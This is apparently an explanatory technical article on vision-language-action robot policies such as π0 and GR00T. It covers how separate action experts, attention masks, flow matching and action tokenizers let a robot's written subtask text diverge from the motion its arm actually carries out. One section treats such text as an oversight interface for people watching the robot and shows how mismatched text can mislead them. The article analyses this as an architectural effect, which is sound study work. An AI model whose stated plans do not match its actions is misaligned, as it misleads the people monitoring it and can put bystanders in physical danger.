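# How separate action experts let a robot policy's text and motion diverge

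## Robot policies that write text and produce motion

A robot policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Since 2023, many research groups have built policies from language models, so the system that moves the arm can often also write text, including descriptions of what the arm is about to do. For example, a robot clearing a kitchen may write "pick up the plate" just before its gripper closes. But in many recent designs, different parts of the network produce the text and the motion, and the architecture doesn't force them to agree.

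### The parts of a policy

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network pretrained on images and text that takes both as input and writes text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that is built from a VLM and turns camera images and an instruction into motion. The pretrained VLM inside it is called the backbone. Each layer of the backbone computes long lists of numbers called activations. An output layer called the language head turns the final activations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model writes a sentence by sampling from these probabilities one token at a time.

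Motion consists of commands such as target joint angles. Most current policies for robot arms predict a short sequence of future commands at once, called an action chunk. The π0 policy from the company Physical Intelligence (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024) predicts 50 commands at a time, which is one second of movement at its top rate of 50 commands per second (50 Hz).

Engineers train these networks by gradient descent. A loss function L measures how wrong an output is, and the gradient gives how much the loss would change if each weight (one of the network's billions of adjustable numbers) changed slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η is the step size. The program computes the gradient backwards, from the output through every layer that contributed to it, so an error in the robot's motion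 can change weights that its sentences also depend on.

### From action tokens to action experts

The first VLAs had no separate component for motion. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term VLA, divided each continuous dimension of the robot's movement into 256 bins and assigned each bin a token from the VLM's existing vocabulary. Each command became a string of eight integers, which the language head predicted the same way it predicted words. Tokens that encode motion this way are called action tokens.

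One variant of RT-2 wrote a plan before acting. Given "I'm hungry", it wrote that it would pick a chocolate bar, then wrote the eight integers for the arm. The same weights generate the plan and the integers as one string, and the plan is part of the network's input when it computes the integers. It is hard to see how text and motion could be linked much more closely. Still, nothing guarantees that the integers will move the arm to the chocolate, and Brohan and colleagues assessed this variant only qualitatively.

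*OpenVLA* (2024) used the same approach in an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers replaced the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary with action tokens. They computed the loss only on action tokens, so the robot training did not train the model to write sentences.

Action tokens limited speed and precision. The largest RT-2 ran at 1 to 3 Hz and OpenVLA at about 6 Hz because a large network had to produce each command token by token. Binning is also poorly suited to fast, delicate work such as folding laundry. In October 2024, π0 addressed both problems with an action expert, a separate and smaller set of weights that reads the backbone's activations and outputs continuous motion. The expert learns by flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into an action chunk in a few steps. NVIDIA's humanoid-robot model *GR00T N1* followed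 in March 2025 with a similar division between a VLM running at 10 Hz and an action module issuing commands at 120 Hz.

Separate action experts have remained in use. In *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), one model writes a short phrase about its next step, then produces the motion through an action expert. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) keeps an action expert of 860 million parameters beside a backbone of 4 billion. π0.7 may no longer be Physical Intelligence's newest model, since the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offers outside developers an unnamed "latest model". Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, call the flow-matching expert the current default in frontier systems. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from October and November 2026, instead control robot arms by writing and running code,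 so the text they write is the program that moves the arm.

### Which text describes the motion

A VLA with a working language head can write several kinds of text. Subtask text is a short phrase, such as "pick up the plate", meant to describe the policy's next motion. A rationale is longer and only partly about the next motion. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to write its whole plan, then what it had already done, then what it needed to do now; only the last of these describes the motion about to start. An answer to a question such as "How many cups are on the counter?" is unrelated to where the arm goes. In π0.5 the same language head produces both answers and subtask text, so a policy can be good at one and poor at the other without any visible change in how it writes.

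In π0.7, the subtask text comes either from a separate high-level policy with the same architecture or from a person coaching the robot. If a person supplies the text and the arm does something else, the robot has failed to follow an instruction. The question of whether the system's text matches its motion arises only when the system wrote the text itself.

### Text-motion divergence and its neighbours

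Text-motion divergence occurs when a policy's text describes one behaviour while its motion carries out another. The closest published definition is Wu and colleagues' "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap", a misalignment between a policy's written plan and the physical outcome of the actions that follow. Their score measures whether the robot's later observations satisfy the subgoal in the text, averaged over the randomness in the policy and in the world. In their example, the text refers to the alphabet soup, but the gripper takes the cream cheese. Their definition is broader than text-motion divergence because it also covers imprecise motion towards the right target.

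Three other failures are easy to mistake for divergence. Suppose a kitchen counter holds a plate, a cup and a sponge, and a person tells the robot to put the dishes in the sink.

| Case | What the policy writes | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| Text-motion divergence | "pick up the plate" | Puts the cup in the sink |
| Failure to follow the instruction | "pick up the sponge" | Puts the sponge in the sink |
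| Clumsy execution | "pick up the plate" | Reaches the plate and loses its grip on the rim |
| Lost ability to answer questions | "seven", when asked how many cups there are | Puts the plate in the sink |

In the divergence case, the robot still carries out the person's command. It puts a cup, which is a dish, in the sink, so an evaluator scoring the task would mark the step as a success. In the sponge case, the text and the motion agree but the command fails, and someone reading the text could have caught the mistake before the gripper closed. Both failures can occur together if the policy writes "pick up the plate" and the arm takes the sponge.

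Researchers measure instruction following, which is whether the motion carries out a person's command, far more often than they measure divergence. Black and colleagues tested π0.5 with a language-following rate (how often the robot selects the object named in the command) and a success rate (how often that object ends up in the right place), neither of which measures whether the motion matches what the policy wrote.

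Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Not in Control* that a policy can succeed by inferring the task from the scene, so success alone doesn't show that it followed the instruction. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction, substituting another valid target, an arbitrary noun or an unrelated sentence. The policies' intermediate action predictions responded to the changed words, but the instruction tokens contributed only weakly to the final action. A policy's own text may likewise match its motion without influencing it. If the only object on a counter is a plate, the scene may be enough to make the policy both write "pick up the plate" and reach for it, so the match is weak evidence that either depends on the other.

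In clumsy execution, the robot pursues the stated goal but lacks the skill to carry it out well. Some systems distinguish this from pursuing the wrong goal. In *RoboThink* (2026), a reasoning agent watches the robot and sends corrections for wrong goals and poor execution through separate channels. Other systems group the two together. Human annotators labeled both failed grasps and wrong subtasks as "mistakes" in the training data for π0.7, so a count of those labels could not show how often the robot went after the wrong object. The two can also be hard to distinguish by watching the robot. If the gripper comes down between the plate and the cup, it may take several repeats to tell whether the robot aimed badly or had a different target.

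Wu and colleagues fine-tuned π0 to write plans and tested it on simulated tasks like those in its training data. They found that the written text was 100% accurate and that most task failures came from motion that did not carry out the plan. This is good evidence that a policy can write correct text and still fail at the motion. But the failures presumably include many dropped objects, so they don't measure how often text and motion diverge.

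Robot training can cause a policy to lose its ability to answer questions, which is a fault in the text alone. Kadam and Parsa note that attaching an untrained action expert to a pretrained VLM can damage the VLM's semantic knowledge. A policy with this damage might miscount the cups but still write the right subtask and carry it out. Another policy might answer every question about the kitchen correctly even though its action expert's output barely depends on the subtask text. A good question-answering score is therefore no evidence that the text matches the motion.

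### Why the match matters to a reader

According to *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), the works that introduced written reasoning in robot policies offer it as an oversight interface, meaning text that a person can read and edit to correct the robot. Text is easier to monitor than an action chunk, which is a table of joint targets. At 50 Hz, π0.7 spends half a second or less on each chunk, because it executes only 15 or 25 of the 50 steps before moving to a new one. A person can read "pick up the plate" in that time, but not a table of joint targets.

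A person who relies on the robot's text can be hurt if the text is wrong. Someone who reads "pick up the plate" may leave a hand beside the knife block. If the arm then reaches for a knife, the text has made the situation more dangerous, because without it the person would have watched the arm. Editing the text also won't correct the robot if the motion doesn't depend on the text. Replacing "plate" with "cup" would change the words on the screen but not the arm's path.

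### Four links between text and motion

Whether text and motion stay together depends on what connects them. There are four candidates, and a design can keep some while cutting others.

- Shared activations. The action expert reads activations from the same backbone that feeds the language head. If the backbone represents the plate as the next target, both outputs can draw on that. They need not, because the activations carry information about the cup as well, and two sets of weights can learn to pick out different things from the same numbers.
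- Shared gradients. If the action expert's loss flows back into the backbone, errors in motion reshape the weights that also produce text. π0.7 blocks this flow with a stop-gradient, an operation that passes values forward unchanged and lets no training signal back, as part of a recipe called knowledge insulation.
- Paired data. Training examples can join a recorded movement to a phrase that describes it. For π0.5, human annotators labelled the subtasks in multi-step robot recordings. Captions and questions from the web have no movement attached, so they teach the language head without tying it to the arm. Pairing is also an indirect tie: Wu and colleagues observe that the usual training objective rewards imitation of the recorded text and of the recorded actions, and does not explicitly reward a match between the two outputs.
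- Order and timing. Text can steer motion only if the policy writes it first and the action expert then reads it. Text that arrives afterwards, or that the action expert never reads, is at best a report. Age matters as well. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) argues that a single step of written reasoning can span many action chunks while being only weakly coupled to the action the robot needs now. A phrase can be accurate when the policy writes it and out of date a few seconds later, with "pick up the plate" still on the screen after the plate is in the sink.

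## The action expert and what it reads from the language model

Apart from the robot's joint angles, an action expert gets all its information about the scene and the instruction from the backbone's activations. In Physical Intelligence's π0 and its successors, the expert runs alongside the backbone and reads from it at every layer. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1 models, a separate network reads the activations of a single layer after the backbone has run.

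### One forward pass in π0

Both designs use transformers. A transformer keeps one vector of activations for each position in its input, where a position might be a patch of an image, a word, or one future command. In each layer, every position computes three new vectors from its activations: a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value it takes in:

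output of position i = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · vⱼ, where the weights pᵢⱼ come from a softmax over the matches qᵢ · kⱼ

Attention uses a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately, so information can only move between positions through attention.

Black and colleagues built π0 as a single transformer with two sets of weights. The larger set is the backbone, a 3-billion-parameter VLM called PaliGemma, which processes the two or three camera images and the prompt. The smaller set is the action expert, which has about 300 million parameters and starts training from random values. It processes the robot's joint angles and 50 vectors of random noise, one for each command in the action chunk.

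In each of the 18 layers, the expert's positions compute queries with their own weights and match them against the backbone's keys as well as each other's. The backbone's vectors are 2,048 numbers wide and the expert's are 1,024, but the expert can still attend to the backbone because the two sets of weights produce queries, keys and values of the same size (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*). After the last layer, a linear map turns the expert's 50 outputs into a correction to the noise. The expert repeats the process ten times to produce the action chunk.

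The backbone runs only once per chunk because its keys and values stay the same through all ten passes of the expert, so the program can store and reuse them. With three cameras and a consumer graphics card (an RTX 4090), encoding the images takes 14 ms, the backbone 32 ms, and all ten passes of the expert 27 ms, for a total of 73 ms. A 50 Hz robot then executes 25 commands, half a second of movement, before π0 computes the next chunk. According to Driess and colleagues, π0-FAST, a version of π0 that writes action tokens one by one, takes about 750 ms to produce a one-second chunk on the same type of card. Black and colleagues found that separate weights for the robot's state and actions worked better than a single set for everything.

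π0.7 keeps this layout at a larger scale, with 860 million parameters in the expert and 4 billion in the backbone, 400 million of which belong to a vision encoder. Ai and colleagues use five passes instead of π0's ten. The joint angles go to the backbone, as they already did in π0.5, whereas in π0 they go to the expert. A chunk takes 38 ms on a data-center graphics card (an H100) in the smallest configuration. It takes up to 127 ms when the model also processes past video frames and subgoal images, which are generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

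### The attention mask

A transformer's attention mask sets which positions can read which others. The table gives the mask for π0.5, and each row shows which columns its positions can read. Black and colleagues describe the cells for the prompt, the action tokens and the continuous action. The cells for written text follow from the fact that a language model writes each word based only on what comes before it.

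| | Images and prompt | Written text | Action tokens | Continuous action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Images and prompt** | Reads | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| **Written text** | Reads | Reads earlier words | Blocked | Blocked |
| **Action tokens** | Reads | Reads, if present | Reads earlier tokens | Blocked |
| **Continuous action** | Reads | Reads, if present | Blocked | Reads |

"If present" matters a great deal, because systems differ in whether the policy's own text is in the sequence when the expert runs.

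The image and prompt positions cannot read the text the model writes or the action tokens, because the model computes these positions before the later ones exist. During training, the action tokens also encode the recorded movement that the expert is supposed to predict. If the prompt positions could read those tokens, the expert could get that movement indirectly by reading the prompt.

The mask stops the action tokens and the continuous action from attending to each other for a similar reason. Both encode the same movement, and Black and colleagues wanted to stop information leaking between them. An expert that could attend to the tokens might learn to copy them instead of working out the motion from the cameras. In π0.7 the action tokens exist only during training, so an expert that relied on copying would have no tokens to copy when controlling a real robot.

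In the rest of the last column, images, prompt and written text cannot read the continuous action. π0 also blocks this access. Black and colleagues explain that PaliGemma's pretraining included no robot commands, so blocking them keeps the model's inputs close to its training data. This also saves time. If the prompt's positions could read the noisy commands, their keys and values would change on every pass, and the backbone would have to run ten times per chunk. At 32 ms per run, that would take 320 ms instead of 32.

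Within the policy, information passes only from the backbone to the expert, so no word the policy writes can depend on the chunk the expert is currently producing. "Pick up the plate" is at best a forecast by one set of weights of what another set will do. The backbone receives information about what the arm actually did only afterwards, from the next camera images and, in π0.5 and π0.7, the next joint angles.

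The forecast also can't account for the random noise that the action expert starts from, because the language head has no access to it. When two movements are both plausible, that noise can determine which one the expert produces, so even a perfect description of everything in the backbone might not show whether the arm will go left or right.

The mask only governs the forward pass. During training, the expert's errors can still change the backbone's weights unless a stop-gradient prevents it.

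### GR00T's separate transformer

*GR00T N1* has two networks instead of one network with two sets of weights. The first, a vision-language model called Eagle-2, encodes each camera image as 64 vectors and processes them together with the task text. The second is a diffusion transformer, which refines noise into an output over several passes. It receives the robot's state and 16 noisy commands.

The diffusion transformer alternates between self-attention and cross-attention layers. In self-attention layers, the noisy commands and the robot's state attend to each other. In cross-attention layers, they supply the queries, while the VLM's activations supply the keys and values. Information can flow only from the VLM to the commands, so this design needs no mask to keep the commands out of the VLM. Producing a chunk takes four passes and 63.9 ms on an L40 data-center GPU. Each chunk's 16 commands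 last about 133 ms at 120 commands per second, so the model has time to compute the next chunk before the current one runs out.

The action module reads activations from the VLM's 12th layer, whereas a language head would read from the last. NVIDIA's researchers found that reading from a middle layer was faster and gave a higher success rate. The reason for the higher success rate isn't obvious, but one plausible explanation is that a language model's last layers specialize in choosing the next word, which isn't useful for controlling an arm.

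NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7, a 3-billion-parameter model, in April 2026. The company describes it as a drop-in replacement for N1.6, with a new backbone (Cosmos-Reason2-2B) and pretraining on about 20,000 hours of first-person video of people at work. NVIDIA calls N1.7 a "reasoning" model and attributes the reasoning to the backbone, which breaks tasks into steps and produces "high-level action tokens". These tokens are activation vectors, not discrete symbols like those that RT-2 and OpenVLA output.

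This reasoning doesn't have to be in words. According to Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, an NVIDIA deployment tutorial, the program that loads the model deletes the top 12 of the backbone's 28 text layers before the robot runs. The robot still works, but the loaded policy can no longer generate text in the usual way, because the language head was trained on the output of layer 28. If a system built on N1.7 displays a plan in English, another model or a fuller copy of this one must have written it.

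| | Backbone | Action module | What the module reads | Passes | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 3B | 300M | Every layer | 10 | 73 ms (RTX 4090) |
| π0.7 | 4B | 860M | Every layer | 5 | 38–127 ms (H100) |
| GR00T N1 | 1.34B | About 860M | Layer 12 | 4 | 63.9 ms (L40) |
| GR00T N1.7 | 16 of 28 text layers of a 2B model | 32 layers | Layer 16 | 4 | 40–126 ms (Jetson Thor) |

The times come from different hardware and different numbers of cameras, so they are weak evidence of which design is faster. Each time covers a whole chunk of commands, so a model that takes 73 ms can still drive a robot at 50 commands per second.

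NVIDIA has since moved away from this layout. At its GTC conference in 2026, it previewed a successor with what it calls a world action model architecture, and that November NVIDIA's *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) introduced GR00T 2. According to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), a single diffusion transformer in GR00T 2 predicts future camera images and robot actions together. A separate reasoning model plans the task and checks the results. NVIDIA planned to release the weights and code in December 2026. If the planner and GR00T 2 exchange only instructions and observations, they share no activations, and whether the arm's motion matches the planner's text depends entirely on how well GR00T 2 follows instructions. The predicted images may be a better guide to the next movement than the text, since the same network produces the images and the motion.

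### Text as a lossy readout

Both families compute the arm's motion without using the language head. π0 uses only the transformer's outputs at the 50 command positions. If the language head were skipped, the arm would move in exactly the same way. Text that the model writes can affect the motion only if it is fed back in as input, where it becomes activations like any other part of the prompt.

Text also carries much less information than the activations. If a model picks each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, a token carries at most 18 bits, and a five-token phrase such as a subtask carries at most 90. In π0, the expert can read a key and a value of 256 numbers each from every image or prompt position in each of 18 layers, which makes 9,216 numbers per position. Many of these numbers are surely redundant, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but a great many different internal states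 must still produce the same sentence.

The action expert produces motion from the backbone's activations and a noise sample. Two different sets of activations can produce the same text but different motions, even when the noise is the same. The architecture allows this because the expert can respond to any difference between the activations, including one that doesn't change the text.

Most of what "pick up the plate" leaves out is detail that a summary should omit, like the angle of the wrist. The text can mislead when it also omits information about the choice of target. If the backbone favors the plate only slightly over the cup, the text is the same as it would be if the cup weren't there.

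A toy example shows how far apart the two outputs can drift even if nothing malfunctions. Take the counter with a plate and a cup, and suppose that the people who recorded the training data picked up the plate first 60% of the time and the cup first 40% of the time. A language head that has learned this perfectly writes "plate" with probability 0.6. An expert that has learned it perfectly reaches for the plate with probability 0.6. If the expert doesn't read the text, the two choices are separate draws, and they agree with probability

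0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

The text misdescribes the motion 48% of the time. Always writing the likelier word only lowers this to 40%, because the arm still reaches for the cup that often. Both outputs depend on the same activations, which correctly represent the odds but don't contain a decision.

Text and motion could still agree in two ways. The expert could read the written word and learn from the training data to act on it, and agreement could then in principle approach 100%. Or the backbone could settle on one object before either output begins, so that "plate" is already fixed in the activations both outputs use. This second possibility is the best reason to expect shared activations to keep text and motion consistent, and it may well happen in scenes where only one next step makes sense. But the usual training doesn't require it, because a model that hasn't settled on an object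 before the outputs begin can imitate the recordings just as well.

The robot's text and motion probably diverge most often in scenes where several next steps are reasonable, such as a counter full of dishes, which are also the scenes where a bystander most needs the text.

π0's expert can read from the backbone's late layers, where a language model presumably comes closest to choosing its words, while GR00T N1's action module reads from layer 12. If a choice between plate and cup emerges only in the upper layers, π0's expert could pick it up but GR00T N1's module could not. Even π0's expert can't read the output of the last layer, which goes only to the language head, because the expert reads keys and values that the backbone computes at the start of each layer.

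### How the experts respond to a changed instruction

How much an action expert depends on language is something researchers can test. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked inside the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 while changing the instruction. They used versions of both models fine-tuned on LIBERO-10, a set of ten multi-step tasks for a simulated robot arm, and sampled 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations. The images and the robot's state stayed the same. Only the instruction changed, in one of five ways:

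- a synonym replaced a verb or noun;
- a more general word replaced it, such as "fruit" for "apple";
- a direction was reversed, such as "left" to "right";
- an object that appears in no LIBERO scene replaced the real one;
- the instruction disappeared, leaving an empty string.

One experiment used activation patching to find which layers mattered. It ran the model on the original instruction and on the changed one, saving the activations from both runs. It then repeated the changed run with one layer's activations replaced by those from the original run, and measured how this affected the error M, the gap between the predicted motion and the recorded demonstration. A large effect means that the layer carries information from the instruction that affects the motion.

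Doing this for every layer is expensive, so for most of the analysis they used a cheaper estimate called attribution patching. It multiplies the difference between the two sets of activations by the gradient of the error:

estimated effect ≈ (a_original − a_changed) · ∂M/∂a_changed

They also compared the overall structure of the activations before and after the change, using a similarity score called centered kernel alignment (CKA).

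Reversing directions in the instruction had the largest estimated effect in both models. Removing the instruction also had a strong effect. Naming an object that was not in the scene had surprisingly little effect. In GR00T N1.7, it had almost the same effect as replacing the noun with a synonym, even though the robot could not have carried out the new instruction. π0.5 responded slightly more to changed verbs than to changed nouns, while GR00T N1.7 responded more to changed nouns.

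The models also differed in where language had its effect. GR00T N1.7 further restricts its cross-attention so that, by default, only every fourth layer of the diffusion transformer (8 of 32) reads the text positions. The CKA scores showed a matching four-layer pattern, and the estimated effects were strongest in the first ten or so layers. In π0.5, the estimated effects were spread over the earliest layers, a region around layer 6, and the layers after layer 12.

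This comparison relies on an estimate that takes less compute than full activation patching. Wulff and Cangelosi checked the estimate against full patching on a subset of layers. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.946, but for π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. With reversed directions, the estimate for π0.5 had the wrong sign. It also tended to understate the effects in π0.5, so the finding that GR00T N1.7 is more sensitive to language overall should be discounted somewhat. The layer map looks reliable for GR00T N1.7 and much less reliable for π0.5, although full patching also found effects in π0.5's early layers.

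Wulff and Cangelosi hypothesize that shared attention spreads language through the expert, while cross-attention concentrates it. The GR00T pattern lines up very well with the layers that read text, but the two models also differ in backbone, size and training data. Testing the hypothesis properly would take two policies that differ only in how the expert connects to the backbone.

A second limit is that the error always measures distance from the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right plate and the model correctly aims for the right plate, its error goes up. A large effect therefore shows that the words influenced the motion, but not whether the model understood them. The study also didn't have the robot act on the changed instructions, so it's unclear how often the arm would have ended up somewhere else.

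In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction in the instruction barely changed the overall structure of the activations, yet it had some of the largest effects on the predicted motion. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that words like "left" and "right" have very similar representations, so a small shift is enough to redirect the arm. The result shows that the action module can be very sensitive to small differences in what it reads, so two internal states can be nearly identical by a standard measure and still produce different motions. It isn't an example of one sentence leading to two motions, because the words differed too.

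The weak response to absent objects is harder to interpret. In LIBERO the scene often reveals the task, and an arm told to fetch something that isn't there has little else to guide it. Wulff and Cangelosi connect their results to a March 2026 study by Grant and colleagues, which found that fine-tuned policies behaved almost the same without an instruction once the researchers supplied the right visual activations. A cup that is on the counter might attract the arm more than an absent object does. Still, if a noun in a person's instruction has so little influence in a familiar scene, there's no reason to assume it would have more when the policy writes it.

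## Flow matching, action tokens and the combined training loss

π0.5 and its successors learn each recorded robot movement in two forms. The action expert learns it as continuous numbers, through flow matching, and the backbone learns it as a string of action tokens. A single loss adds the errors on both to the errors on text.

### Flow matching

In each training step, the program takes a recorded action chunk a, draws random noise ω of the same shape from a normal distribution, and picks a time τ between 0 and 1. It then mixes the two:

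x = τa + (1 − τ)ω

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The expert receives x and τ, reads the backbone's activations, and outputs a vector f that should equal the noise minus the movement. The loss is the squared error:

L_flow = ‖(ω − a) − f‖²

The expert can't recover ω and a exactly, because many pairs could have produced the same x. The output with the lowest expected error is the average of ω − a over those pairs. Driess and colleagues, following π0, pick τ from a distribution that favors low values, so about 65% of the mixtures contain more noise than movement.

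To produce motion, the expert starts from pure noise at τ = 0 and takes ten steps of size 0.1:

x ← x − 0.1 · f

The minus sign is there because ω − a points from the movement to the noise, and sampling goes the other way. Black and colleagues also define the target as noise minus movement for π0, but their sampling rule adds the output, which would move the sample away from the movement. This is presumably a misprint, since the robots worked. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) defines the target as movement minus noise, so its sampler can add the output. Either convention works if training and sampling use the same one.

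### Two cups

Suppose the action is a single number, where −1 means reaching for a cup on the left and +1 means reaching for a cup on the right. The people who recorded the data chose each cup half the time, and nothing in the images or the instruction favors either. A network trained to predict the action directly with a squared-error loss would output the average, 0, so the gripper would come down between the cups.

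Flow matching avoids this. Given a mixture x at time τ, the expected action is

E[a | x] = tanh(τx / (1 − τ)²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If the action was +1, x follows a bell curve centered on +τ, and if it was −1, a bell curve centered on −τ. Both have a standard deviation of 1 − τ, and the tanh compares their heights at x. Since ω = (x − τa)/(1 − τ), a perfectly trained expert outputs

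f = (x − E[a | x]) / (1 − τ)

The table follows a sample that starts at 0.5, leaving out some of the ten steps.

| τ | x before the step | Expected action | Expert's output f | x after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.37 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.91 | −1.26 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.00 | −1.57 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 1.00 | −1.57 | 1.00 |

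At first the sample drifts toward the middle, because pure noise contains no information about the cup and the expected action is 0. As τ grows, a positive x becomes stronger evidence for the right cup, so the expected action and the sample both move toward +1. A sample that starts at −0.5 mirrors this path and ends at −1. The sample never crosses zero, so the sign of the starting noise determines the choice of cup. Even a sample that starts at 0.01 ends at +1.

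A real chunk has far more dimensions. π0.5's mobile robots have 18 or 19 controlled dimensions, so a 50-command chunk starts as at least 900 random numbers, and the sign of any single number doesn't decide the target. But the starting noise is still the only thing that can vary once the backbone has run.

Other inputs can still move the dividing line. If 60% of the recordings went right, the line would be at about −0.25 instead of 0 (for a sampler with very small steps), and 60% of starting values would end up on the right. Written text could also move the line. If the expert reads "left cup" and has learned that the recorded arm always went left after those words, nearly every starting value leads to the left cup, and the noise affects only details of the path.

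π0.7 has a way to strengthen this effect, although its developers used it for something else. Ai and colleagues randomly remove parts of the prompt during training, so the expert can run with or without any given part. At run time, the sampler can compute both outputs and exaggerate the difference:

guided output = output with the part + β · (output with the part − output without it)

This is called classifier-free guidance. Ai and colleagues applied it to labels for speed and quality, with β between 1.3 and 2.2, but they note that it works for any part of the prompt. Applying it to the subtask text would presumably steer the arm more strongly toward the named object.

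*Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) builds the starting point for flow matching from the robot's recently executed actions instead of random noise. In the two-cup case, if the arm were already drifting left, the starting values would reflect that drift. A language head with access to the same recent motion could in principle predict the choice, which it can't do when the choice depends on noise drawn inside the action expert.

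Some VLAs use diffusion heads, which also turn noise into actions over several passes. The network usually learns to estimate the noise in a corrupted action, and the sampler removes a little of it at a time. Many samplers add some fresh noise after each step, so the choice between the cups can stay open after sampling starts. Others, such as the DDIM sampler in *LAST* (2026), typically add none. Diffusion heads also tend to be slower. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) lists 50 to 100 steps for the diffusion policies Octo, RDT-1B and CogACT, against 10 for the π0 family. The names overlap. Black and colleagues call flow matching a variant of diffusion, and Wulff and Cangelosi note that the "diffusion transformer" in GR00T N1.7 learns by flow matching.

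### FAST

The 256-bin action tokens of RT-2 and OpenVLA work badly at high control rates. A one-second chunk of actions for a two-armed robot at 50 Hz takes 700 tokens. Most of these are nearly the same as the token for the same joint in the previous command, so a model can get a low loss by copying earlier tokens.

In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem on a toy task. They trained a small transformer to draw a smooth curve through four points, and varied the number of binned values representing the curve from 25 to 800. The error rose steeply with the number of values until the model just repeated the first value, although the curve was no harder to draw.

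Their tokenizer, FAST, compresses the chunk first. It scales each dimension so that most values lie between −1 and 1, then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of cosine waves from slow to fast. JPEG compresses images with the same transform. Take a single joint and four commands:

0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5

The transform gives four coefficients:

0.60, −0.32, 0.00, 0.02

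The first is proportional to the average position, the second captures the overall slope, and the last two capture faster wiggles, which this movement barely has. FAST multiplies the coefficients by 10 and rounds them:

6, −3, 0, 0

This quantization step is the only one that loses information. Reversing the transform gives 0.10, 0.22, 0.38 and 0.50, so the largest error is about 0.02.

The last step is byte-pair encoding, which language models also use to split text into tokens. It starts with one token per integer and repeatedly merges the most common neighboring pair into a new token. If "0 0" is common in the training data, it becomes one token, and if −3 often comes before it, all three integers become one token. The chunk is then two tokens, [6] and [−3 0 0], instead of four.

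With several joints, FAST lists the slowest coefficient of every joint first, then the next slowest, and so on. The language head therefore generates the rough shape of the movement before the details. Pertsch and colleagues found that this order made the robot's behavior more stable. In the two-cup case, the first few tokens would presumably determine whether the movement goes left or right, and the later ones would follow that choice because the head predicts each token from the earlier ones.

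FAST cut the shirt-folding chunk from 700 tokens to 53. Policies trained on binned actions made no progress on folding shirts at 50 Hz or clearing a table at 20 Hz, but policies trained on FAST tokens learned both tasks. A version of π0 that generated FAST tokens matched the performance of the flow-matching version with a fifth of the GPU time for training. It also followed instructions more closely on DROID, a set of tabletop tasks in which the flow-matching version often ignored the instruction. Neither policy wrote text about its own motion, so this result only covers how well they followed a person's instructions.

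FAST's advantage over binning shrinks at low control rates. *TOAST* (Shirai, Motoda and colleagues, 2026) compared tokenizers on the LIBERO simulation benchmark, where the arm runs at 10 Hz. With all the training data, binning reached 89.5% success and FAST reached 92.4%.

Shirai and colleagues also point out that different sequences of FAST tokens can decode to the same movement. In the example above, [6 −3] [0 0] decodes to the same four numbers as [6] [−3 0 0], if the vocabulary contains those tokens. FAST always produces the same one of these sequences, and the training loss penalizes the model for predicting the other, even though the arm would move identically. Training on a randomly chosen valid sequence at each step raised LIBERO success from 36.0% to 42.8% with a sixteenth of the data, but only from 90.9% to 91.4% with all of it.

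Some token strings have no meaning. *OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that merged tokens stand for different numbers of coefficients, so a model can output a string that expands to the wrong length. For example, [−3 0 0] [−3 0 0] gives six coefficients for a chunk that needs four. A robot driven by tokens would then have no valid command.

### Learned tokenizers and what the tokens are for

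A learned tokenizer replaces the cosine transform with a neural network. An encoder compresses the chunk into a few vectors, a quantizer replaces each vector with an entry from a fixed list, and a decoder reconstructs the movement. With residual vector quantization (RVQ), the first entry gives a coarse version of a vector and later entries correct the remaining error. *FASTer* (2025) uses this method. Liu and colleagues instead randomly cut off the end of the token string during training, so any opening portion of the string decodes to a complete but rougher movement.

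Recent designs are also meant to give the tokens some visual or semantic content. *ActionPiece* (2026) describes X-Tokenizer, which learns partly from a frozen vision-language model (VLM). The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), from X Square Robot, describes an RVQ tokenizer that aligns its codes with the VLM's visual features and learns to predict the next camera frame.

X Square Robot tested this tokenizer by swapping it for FAST and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. Average task progress on four real-robot tasks was 48.1% with the learned tokens and 29.3% with FAST. Accuracy on a question-answering test was also higher with the learned tokens, at 77.5% compared with 75.7%. The robot never executed either kind of token because flow matching produced all the motion, so the tokenizer could only have helped by changing what the network learned in training.

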